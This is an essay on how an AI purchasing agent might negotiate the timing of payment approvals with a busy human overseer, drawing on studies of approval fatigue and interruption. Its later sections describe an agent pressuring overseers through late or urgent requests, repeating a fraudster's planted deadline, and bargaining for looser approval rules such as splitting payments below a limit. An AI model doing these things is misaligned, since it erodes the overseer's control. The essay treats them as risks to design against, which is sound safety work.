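The best evidence of approval fatigue in people comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published with auto mode. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The two figures come from different people, and those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. But the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that most of the problem existed before fatigue set in.

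*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them, and 20.6% approving by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well underreport that. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what a user wants, because they may reflect tiredness or a rush to finish.

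Fatigue can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. They judged that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, as some people do to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Better timing couldn't have improved approvals in those 80 cases, because the agent wasn't asking for any. It might have kept some of the users from turning requests off, if the annoyance that Adamczyk and Bailey measured is part of why people do so, but that link is an inference.

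#### Uninformative requests

In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, users approved commands whose effects they couldn't see. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file. We can't tell from public reports how often this happens, since people rarely post about an approval that went well. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is better evidence. The best interface in that experiment, which showed the combined effect of the agent's actions, cut approvals of unsafe requests by more than half compared with a short description.

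Anthropic's usage data point the same way. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most single actions are harmless, so the low rejection rate is partly to be expected, and users may reject a plan just because they want something different. Plans also tend to come before the work starts, when the user is probably still paying attention, and there are fewer of them. The difference could therefore come from better information, better timing, fewer requests or all three.

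Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes all three changes. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the task is finished, then lists every file the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and the user decides what to keep. It still asks in advance about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from users. A purchasing agent could similarly collect draft payments for one review, provided none was due before the review.

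#### Lack of expertise

The evidence on expertise is the weakest. Anthropic describes its 1,053 testers as professionals, and they still approved most of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants needed no technical knowledge to judge whether they wanted a lounge pass. Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. None of these researchers compared how experts and beginners handled the same requests. Expertise could still matter a great deal for the supplier payment, where it helps to know what this supplier normally charges and which account it uses.

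Experience with an agent changes how people supervise it. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections.

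Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions the experienced users stopped. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning. This method also requires someone to be watching, and it works best when they can undo what the agent has done. The overseer on stage at 10:40 is not watching and may not be able to recover the $40,000.

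#### A bad moment

Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they reviewed requests less carefully when they were short of time. One said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. But that pressure can last all afternoon, so an agent that waited for a breakpoint, such as when the programmer finished editing a function, would still be asking someone in a hurry. An agent that wanted a careful answer might have to wait until the next day, or use a calendar to find out when the deadline was.

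Of the four causes, uninformative requests have the best support, because researchers reduced bad approvals by changing the information in the request. Approval fatigue comes next, with good evidence that it occurs but uncertainty about the size of its effect. The evidence for bad moments comes from research on security messages and from self-reports. Someone in the middle of a presentation will probably judge a payment badly, but it is much less clear that an agent can improve decisions by choosing among the ordinary moments of a working day.

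### The missing experiment

Yan recommends that future studies vary the timing of decisions and ask people why they approved. Salerno and colleagues cite one experiment on timing, in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. That experiment concerned the stage of the agent's work at which people confirm, and their preference doesn't show that they decide better at that stage.

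A direct test would give people work of their own and have an agent send them payments to approve. Some payments would contain a planted error, such as a changed account number. Everyone would get the same requests, one group at random moments and the other at moments chosen by an interruptibility model. Researchers would count both the bad payments people approved and the good ones they refused, because someone who refused everything would catch every error.

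If requests are held back until the next breakpoint, several could arrive together, and fatigue might cancel any benefit from better timing. The researchers could release the requests one at a time, or add a group that receives the same batches at random moments. They should also include a group that receives silent requests and can answer whenever they like. Adamczyk and Bailey told their students to answer at once, so the moment of arrival mattered more than it would for an overseer who can leave a message until later.

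The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people catch 45% of bad payments at random moments, as Hossain's volunteers did with a short description, and 55% at chosen ones. The researchers would need about 390 bad payments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if each person judged several. If only one payment in a hundred were bad, which might be realistic, each group would need about 39,000 requests. Planting more errors would allow a smaller experiment but make the participants more suspicious than a real overseer.

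Anthropic's study avoided this problem by showing each tester a single dangerous command. Repeating it with half of the testers receiving the command at a breakpoint would come close to the missing experiment. With the same number of people, the repeat would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the refusal rate from 13.6% to 20%. It would also need some safe commands that looked unusual, to check that the testers hadn't become more likely to refuse in general.

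Whether timing improves the overseer's decision could change what the agent should do at 10:40. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the $40,000 payment is wrong, and that waiting until 11:30 would raise the overseer's chance of catching an error by 10 percentage points. Waiting would then save the company $40 on average. With a late fee of $200, waiting would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of missing the 14:00 deadline by more than 20 percentage points. If the overseer would judge the payment equally well at either time, the only benefit of waiting would be less disruption, and the agent should accept far less risk of missing the deadline.

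## Whether an AI agent can negotiate timing with its overseer

The agent could let the overseer choose between 10:40 and 11:30, since the overseer knows whether they have a plane to catch after the presentation. Colleagues settle questions like this in seconds, but they know one another, can read each other's faces and may need a favour in return later. A purchasing agent has no such relationship with its overseer, so findings about office workers may not apply to requests from software.

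### Four ways to interrupt a video game

The closest experiment, reported in McFarlane's *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002), had a computer interrupt 36 people, mostly students, while they played a game. Diplomats jumped from an embassy, and the player moved stretcher-bearers to bounce each one three times to safety. In each round of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small puzzles arrived at unpredictable moments. For each puzzle, the player had to choose which of two coloured shapes matched a third. The puzzle covered the game, and the diplomats kept falling while it was hidden.

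Everyone played with four methods of interruption, after about an hour of practice:

- **Immediate:** each puzzle appeared as soon as it arrived.
- **Negotiated:** a blank puzzle flashed for 0.15 seconds, and the player decided when to open the waiting puzzles and could put them away again.
- **Mediated:** the computer held puzzles back while several diplomats were in the air, unless too many puzzles had piled up.
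- **Scheduled:** the computer showed all waiting puzzles every 25 seconds.

| Measure | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between game and puzzles | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Fewest wrong puzzle answers | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Fewest puzzles left undone | Immediate or mediated | Scheduled or negotiated |
| Promptness in doing puzzles | Immediate | Scheduled or negotiated |
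| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

Negotiation made players more accurate at the game that the puzzles interrupted. They also got fewer puzzles wrong than with immediate interruption, but they attempted fewer, and the share of attempted puzzles they got wrong did not differ significantly. In the payment example, the presentation corresponds to the game and the approval to a puzzle. The experiment therefore suggests that choosing when to handle the approval would help the overseer give the presentation, but not that it would help them judge the payment.

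The drawback of negotiation was delay. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that players were putting the puzzles off rather than using the extra time to choose their answers carefully. Someone who put off a payment in this way could easily miss a 14:00 deadline.

The puzzles were all equally important, though, and had no deadline except the end of the round. The computer also never proposed a time or responded to one, so McFarlane's "negotiation" was closer to leaving a silent message than to the exchanges that Wiberg and Whittaker filmed in an office corridor. The experiment therefore can't show whether agreeing on a time would have reduced the delay.

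The mediated method, which was the most similar of the four to an interruptibility model, produced middling results and had a flaw. It estimated how busy players were from the number of diplomats in the air. While a player was solving puzzles, the diplomats fell to the ground, so the player returned to an empty screen. The computer then classified the player as not busy and sent more puzzles. An approval system could make the same mistake if it treated an overseer who had stopped typing to read a request as free for another one.

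Seventeen players liked the negotiated method best, but 18 preferred one of the others and five ranked it last. Players tended to do best at the game with the method they preferred, which is a reason to let overseers choose. Three players suggested a combination in which the computer normally picks the moment but the player can take over at any time.

### What changes when software does the asking

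When a colleague comes to the door, the interruption is evidence that the matter is important, because the colleague has spent time getting there and will look foolish if it is trivial. Users of Microsoft's Lync assumed that anyone who called them while they appeared busy had a good reason. An AI agent can send the same message every five minutes without losing time or risking embarrassment, so repetition is not evidence of importance.

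A company could restore some of that information by capping how many approval requests make the overseer's phone ring. It can't cap the requests themselves, because the agent isn't allowed to go ahead without an answer. An agent with two rings a day would have to save them for the payments that need them.

Waiting also doesn't inconvenience an agent, so the overseer can say "later" without apologizing or worrying about offending it. The supplier might mind the delay, however, and the overseer can't see the supplier. A human colleague would probably mention that someone had rung twice about the money, so the agent needs to say in its request who else is waiting.

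*Awareness Solutions for Informal Communication Negotiation Support at Work* (Matysiak Szóstek, 2007) found that people negotiating an interruption wanted information about the relationship between the two parties, the subject and the likely length. An agent can supply the subject and length at least as well as a colleague, who often gives neither, but the relationship is harder to replace. In a later experiment by Matysiak Szóstek, people who shared a goal handled interruptions more considerately than people who only expected favours to be returned. The overseer and the agent nominally share the company's goals, but it is unclear whether overseers treat software as a teammate.

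Agents should be better than people at keeping appointments, because software can store a promise and bring it up at the right minute.

### Whether the overseer feels obliged to answer

Busy office workers often feel that they owe a caller a reply. Overseers who feel the same about an agent may approve payments just to get rid of the requests, while those who don't may let the requests lapse. Some evidence supports each outcome, but none of it comes from people approving payments.

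Some of McFarlane's players found it hard to leave a puzzle once they had seen it. The negotiated method let them return to the game whenever they liked, but they stayed until they had emptied the queue. An overseer who similarly finds it hard to leave a request pending can clear it fastest by clicking "approve". According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI produced its output.

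The wording of a request could add to the pressure. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which examines AI companion apps, suggests that turning down a companion's message may feel more like rebuffing someone than switching off a feature. That feeling serves no purpose in a purchasing agent's requests, and a designer can avoid it by leaving out phrases such as "sorry to bother you again".

The delays in McFarlane's game support the opposite worry, that people put off a machine's requests when nothing forces them to respond. That seems the more likely failure for routine requests, since the players put off the puzzles even though they knew the puzzles counted as much as the game. It is also cheaper here, because a lapsed request costs the company a late fee, while a rushed approval could cost it $40,000.

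But one failure can lead to the other. An overseer who feels no obligation to respond at 10:40 may ignore the request until 13:55 and then approve it in a hurry. The best reason to agree on a time instead of only leaving a message is that an appointment at 11:35 lets the overseer decide before the deadline is close. Researchers could measure how often each failure happens by sending people identical requests from a colleague and from an agent, then counting the bad payments they approved and the deadlines they missed.

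### Systems that handle part of the exchange

Software can already answer messages for a busy person. Jain, Farzan and Lee (2022), in *Laila is in a Meeting*, gave 12 people a phone app that learned for a week how quickly they looked at messages. In the second week, when the app predicted that its user wouldn't look at a new message within about seven minutes, it replied that the user might not be available, often with a reason such as a calendar event or the phone being in a bag.

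The app sent 310 replies. Its predictions were 70% accurate, but it missed 55% of the occasions when users were slow. Many participants liked it anyway because they felt less pressure to respond. The average time before they looked at a message rose from 18 minutes to 23, but there was no comparison group, so the app may not have been the cause.

The app's mistakes made work for people. One participant would see a message two seconds after the app had replied and then have to explain that the reply was a false alarm. Another was asleep near a loud air conditioner when the app told the participant's father about a "noisy environment", which made it sound like a party. Some checked their phones more often so they could reply before the app did. Half the participants reported using their phones less, and half reported using them more.

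An overseer's assistant could reply to the purchasing agent in the same way at 10:40, saying that the presentation ends at 11:30. Nobody would need to apologise to the agent if the reply was a false alarm, but a wrong reply could still do harm if the agent then stopped asking or went to a second approver too soon. The reply should therefore update the time at which the agent expects an answer, while the request stays visible to the overseer. This is an inference from a small study of personal messages, most of them sent to people working or studying at home during the pandemic.

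For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users at a large technology company about waiting for agents. The users said they couldn't tell how long a task would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". They wanted help during these waits only if they could start it themselves and ignore it easily. One expected to react to anything more prominent with "don't tell me what to do".

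Sidecar is a panel beside an AI agent's chat where users can ask about the work in progress. It also lists ideas worth exploring and decisions the agent has made that the user never specified. Sixteen people tried it while making videos or simple web applications. They opened 45 of its 112 suggestions and explicitly dismissed only five, since they could leave the rest alone. They spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without Sidecar, and felt their attention was less fragmented. But their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Even suggestions that people can ignore can take effort to read and relate to their work.

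Six participants in the study said that without Sidecar they had to keep checking whether an agent had stalled or needed them, and one said "your vigilance is everywhere". If an agent reliably asked for approval at an agreed time, people might be able to stop checking. The researchers also tried using a language model to predict how long each wait would last, but it tended to overestimate, so they made Sidecar rely on elapsed time instead. An agent that offered to ask for approval "when this batch is finished" could therefore misjudge when that will be, just as people misjudge when a meeting will end.

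An ignored approval request holds up the payment, whereas a Sidecar user who ignores a suggestion still gets a finished video. The request therefore needs to be unobtrusive but easy to find again. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design along these lines, with a prototype but no user study. The design is meant to let people delegate, adjust or check on a task in a few seconds while they concentrate on something else. Each task shrinks to a small label at the edge of the screen. If the agent needs information, its question appears there without taking over the keyboard.

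In the prototype, the question stays until the user reads or dismisses it. An approval request should stay until the overseer decides, because someone might read it during a presentation without answering it. Jin and colleagues recommend keeping a request unobtrusive if it can wait and making it more prominent if delay would cause problems. They also caution that a user who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily prefer silence.

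### A minimal exchange for the 10:40 payment

None of these systems covers the whole exchange. The version below is a construction from the studies above, and nobody has tested it.

1. **State the request.** At 10:40, the agent sends a silent message with the supplier, the amount and the account. It says that the company may not be able to recover the money once it has gone, that the invoice is due at 14:00, and that if nobody answers, the payment will stay blocked and the company will owe a $200 late fee. It also estimates how long the decision will take.
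2. **Propose a time.** The agent suggests 11:35. The overseer can still approve or refuse the payment straight away.
3. **Accept a counter-proposal or a delegate.** The overseer can agree, name another time, choose "I'll come back to it" or pass the request to someone else with authority to approve it. If the overseer names a time after 14:00, the agent repeats what being late would cost and offers 13:30.
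4. **Record the commitment.** The system stores the agreed time where the overseer can see and change it, and the agent sends no reminders before then.
5. **Renegotiate if the commitment fails.** If there is no decision by 11:45, the agent sends one reminder and proposes 12:15. At 13:00, it also asks a second authorised person. At 13:30, it makes the overseer's phone ring. If nobody has approved the payment by 14:00, it stays blocked.

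Ordinary software should keep track of the time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiating with each other closed fewer deals when given the time limit only once than when given the remaining time at every turn. A timer can send the 11:45 reminder even if the model fails to track the time. Under a protocol such as AG-UI, the agent's run ends when it asks for approval, so the surrounding application would have to handle the appointment anyway.

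The application also needs to withdraw messages that are no longer needed. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a design for a system that can revise, postpone or cancel a planned message before sending it. If the overseer approved the payment on a laptop at 13:10, the application would cancel the alert planned for 13:30 and tell the second approver that they no longer needed to decide.

An agent must treat "not now" and "no" differently. In the companion apps that *A Life of Its Own* compares, a refusal might produce only a short pause before the next attempt, or a note about the relationship that the user may never see. When an agent requests approval for a payment, "not now" should set a new time for the request and "no" should close it. The overseer should be able to see which answer the system recorded.

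### Letting a forecast choose the first proposal

The agent could use an interruptibility model to choose 11:35 as the time to propose. A calendar would show when the presentation ends, and records of past requests might show that this overseer usually answers a few minutes after a meeting.

In Wiberg and Whittaker's experiment with the Negotiator, people took about 9 seconds per exchange and needed 2.8 exchanges on average. If overseers were similar, an acceptable first proposal would save about 17 seconds, and a bad one would add about 9 seconds for a counter-proposal. A wrong forecast therefore wastes little of the overseer's time when the agent uses it only to propose a time, as long as the overseer sees the message and can correct it.

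Sensing may also be useful after the overseer has answered. Kim et al. (2019) point out that a driver who says now is a good time may not be able to do anything else safely, since drivers tend to overestimate their abilities. An overseer could similarly tap "approve" at 10:41 while walking back to the lectern. For a payment as large as $40,000, the application could detect the presentation from the calendar and ask the overseer to confirm the account number or keep the 11:35 appointment. For small payments, this extra step would probably annoy people more than it protected the company.

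A forecast can also help the agent decide how to make its request. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020) found in *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* that good moments for a smart speaker to start a conversation at home depended partly on whether people were moving about and who else was there. The overseer is with other people at 10:40, so the agent should not read a supplier's bank details aloud.

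### The attention the exchange uses up

At the Negotiator's average of 26 seconds each, arranging separate times for 60 payments would take 26 minutes. Reviewing the payments would take 33 minutes at the pace of the volunteers Hossain and colleagues tested, so the arranging would take almost as long as the reviewing.

Arranging one session for all the requests that can wait would be better. Jin and colleagues warn that grouping requests can delay an urgent one, so anything due before the session would need its own message. McFarlane's scheduled method, which also grouped interruptions, did worst in the game, but it interrupted players every 25 seconds whatever they were doing. An overseer who picks the time of the session can avoid being interrupted in the middle of other work.

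Many requests don't need an appointment. If an overseer can judge a $50 payment in 16 seconds, arranging a time to do it is a waste. The agent's first message should therefore always include buttons to approve or refuse the request, and offer the proposed time as an alternative.

The frequency of interruptions also matters. McFarlane cites research by Katz in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption because negotiating took too much effort. McFarlane also cites a study by Zijlstra and Roe in which office workers dealt with phone calls at once when there were few and negotiated when there were many. An overseer with one agent that makes two requests a day may want to receive each request immediately.

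### False and second-hand urgency

An agent that negotiates can get a quicker answer by making its request sound urgent, and it can do this without intending to mislead anyone. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports tests in which a claimed deadline was the most effective way to get AI agents to break rules, so an agent may be repeating urgency from someone else's email. For example, a fraudster who wanted the $40,000 would have a reason to write that the supplier must have it by noon.

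The agent can also pressure the overseer without lying, by asking late. A survey of influence techniques in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes models that measure time pressure by comparing the time available with the time required. A request at 10:40 gives the overseer 200 minutes for a decision that might take one. The same request at 13:58 gives them two minutes, which leaves no time to call the supplier about a changed account number. This is a reason to send the request as soon as the agent knows it needs approval, even if it proposes a much later time.

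If the overseer's assistant is a language model, urgent wording could sway it too. In the study of real-time deadlines, the negotiating models closed the most deals when every turn included a warning that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to act with urgency. They closed fewer when given an exact countdown, even though the warning didn't include how much time was left. An assistant that manages the overseer's diary might likewise give the earliest slot to the agent with the most insistent message. This is an inference, since the models in the study were bargaining with each other, not scheduling approvals.

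The safest remedy is to have ordinary code copy the due date and the late fee from a verified invoice into fixed fields in the request. If the deadline comes from an email, the request should show that. The company could also check what happened when its agents missed deadlines they had called urgent, and correct the agents that were often wrong.

### What the agent may not bargain over

The agent may negotiate the timing of an approval, but not whether it needs one. A conversation in ordinary language can easily drift from the first to the second. If the overseer replies that they are busy and the agent offers to go ahead "just this once", the agent is asking for a looser rule when the overseer has little attention to spare for the request. Offering to split a payment into amounts below the approval limit would also be asking for a looser rule.

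The company can prevent this by not allowing standing rules to be changed during the exchange. If the overseer wants the agent to pay this supplier without asking in future, they can change the rule in the settings after the presentation. The overseer should also be able to delegate only to people the company has already authorised, so that the agent can't suggest whoever is likely to answer first.

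Short replies are also dangerous because they can be ambiguous. "Fine" could mean that the overseer agrees to look at the payment at 11:35 or that the agent can send it. The application should have separate buttons for accepting a time and approving a payment, and the approval gate should respond only to the payment button. If the overseer types "fine" instead, the application can book 11:35 without sending the $40,000.
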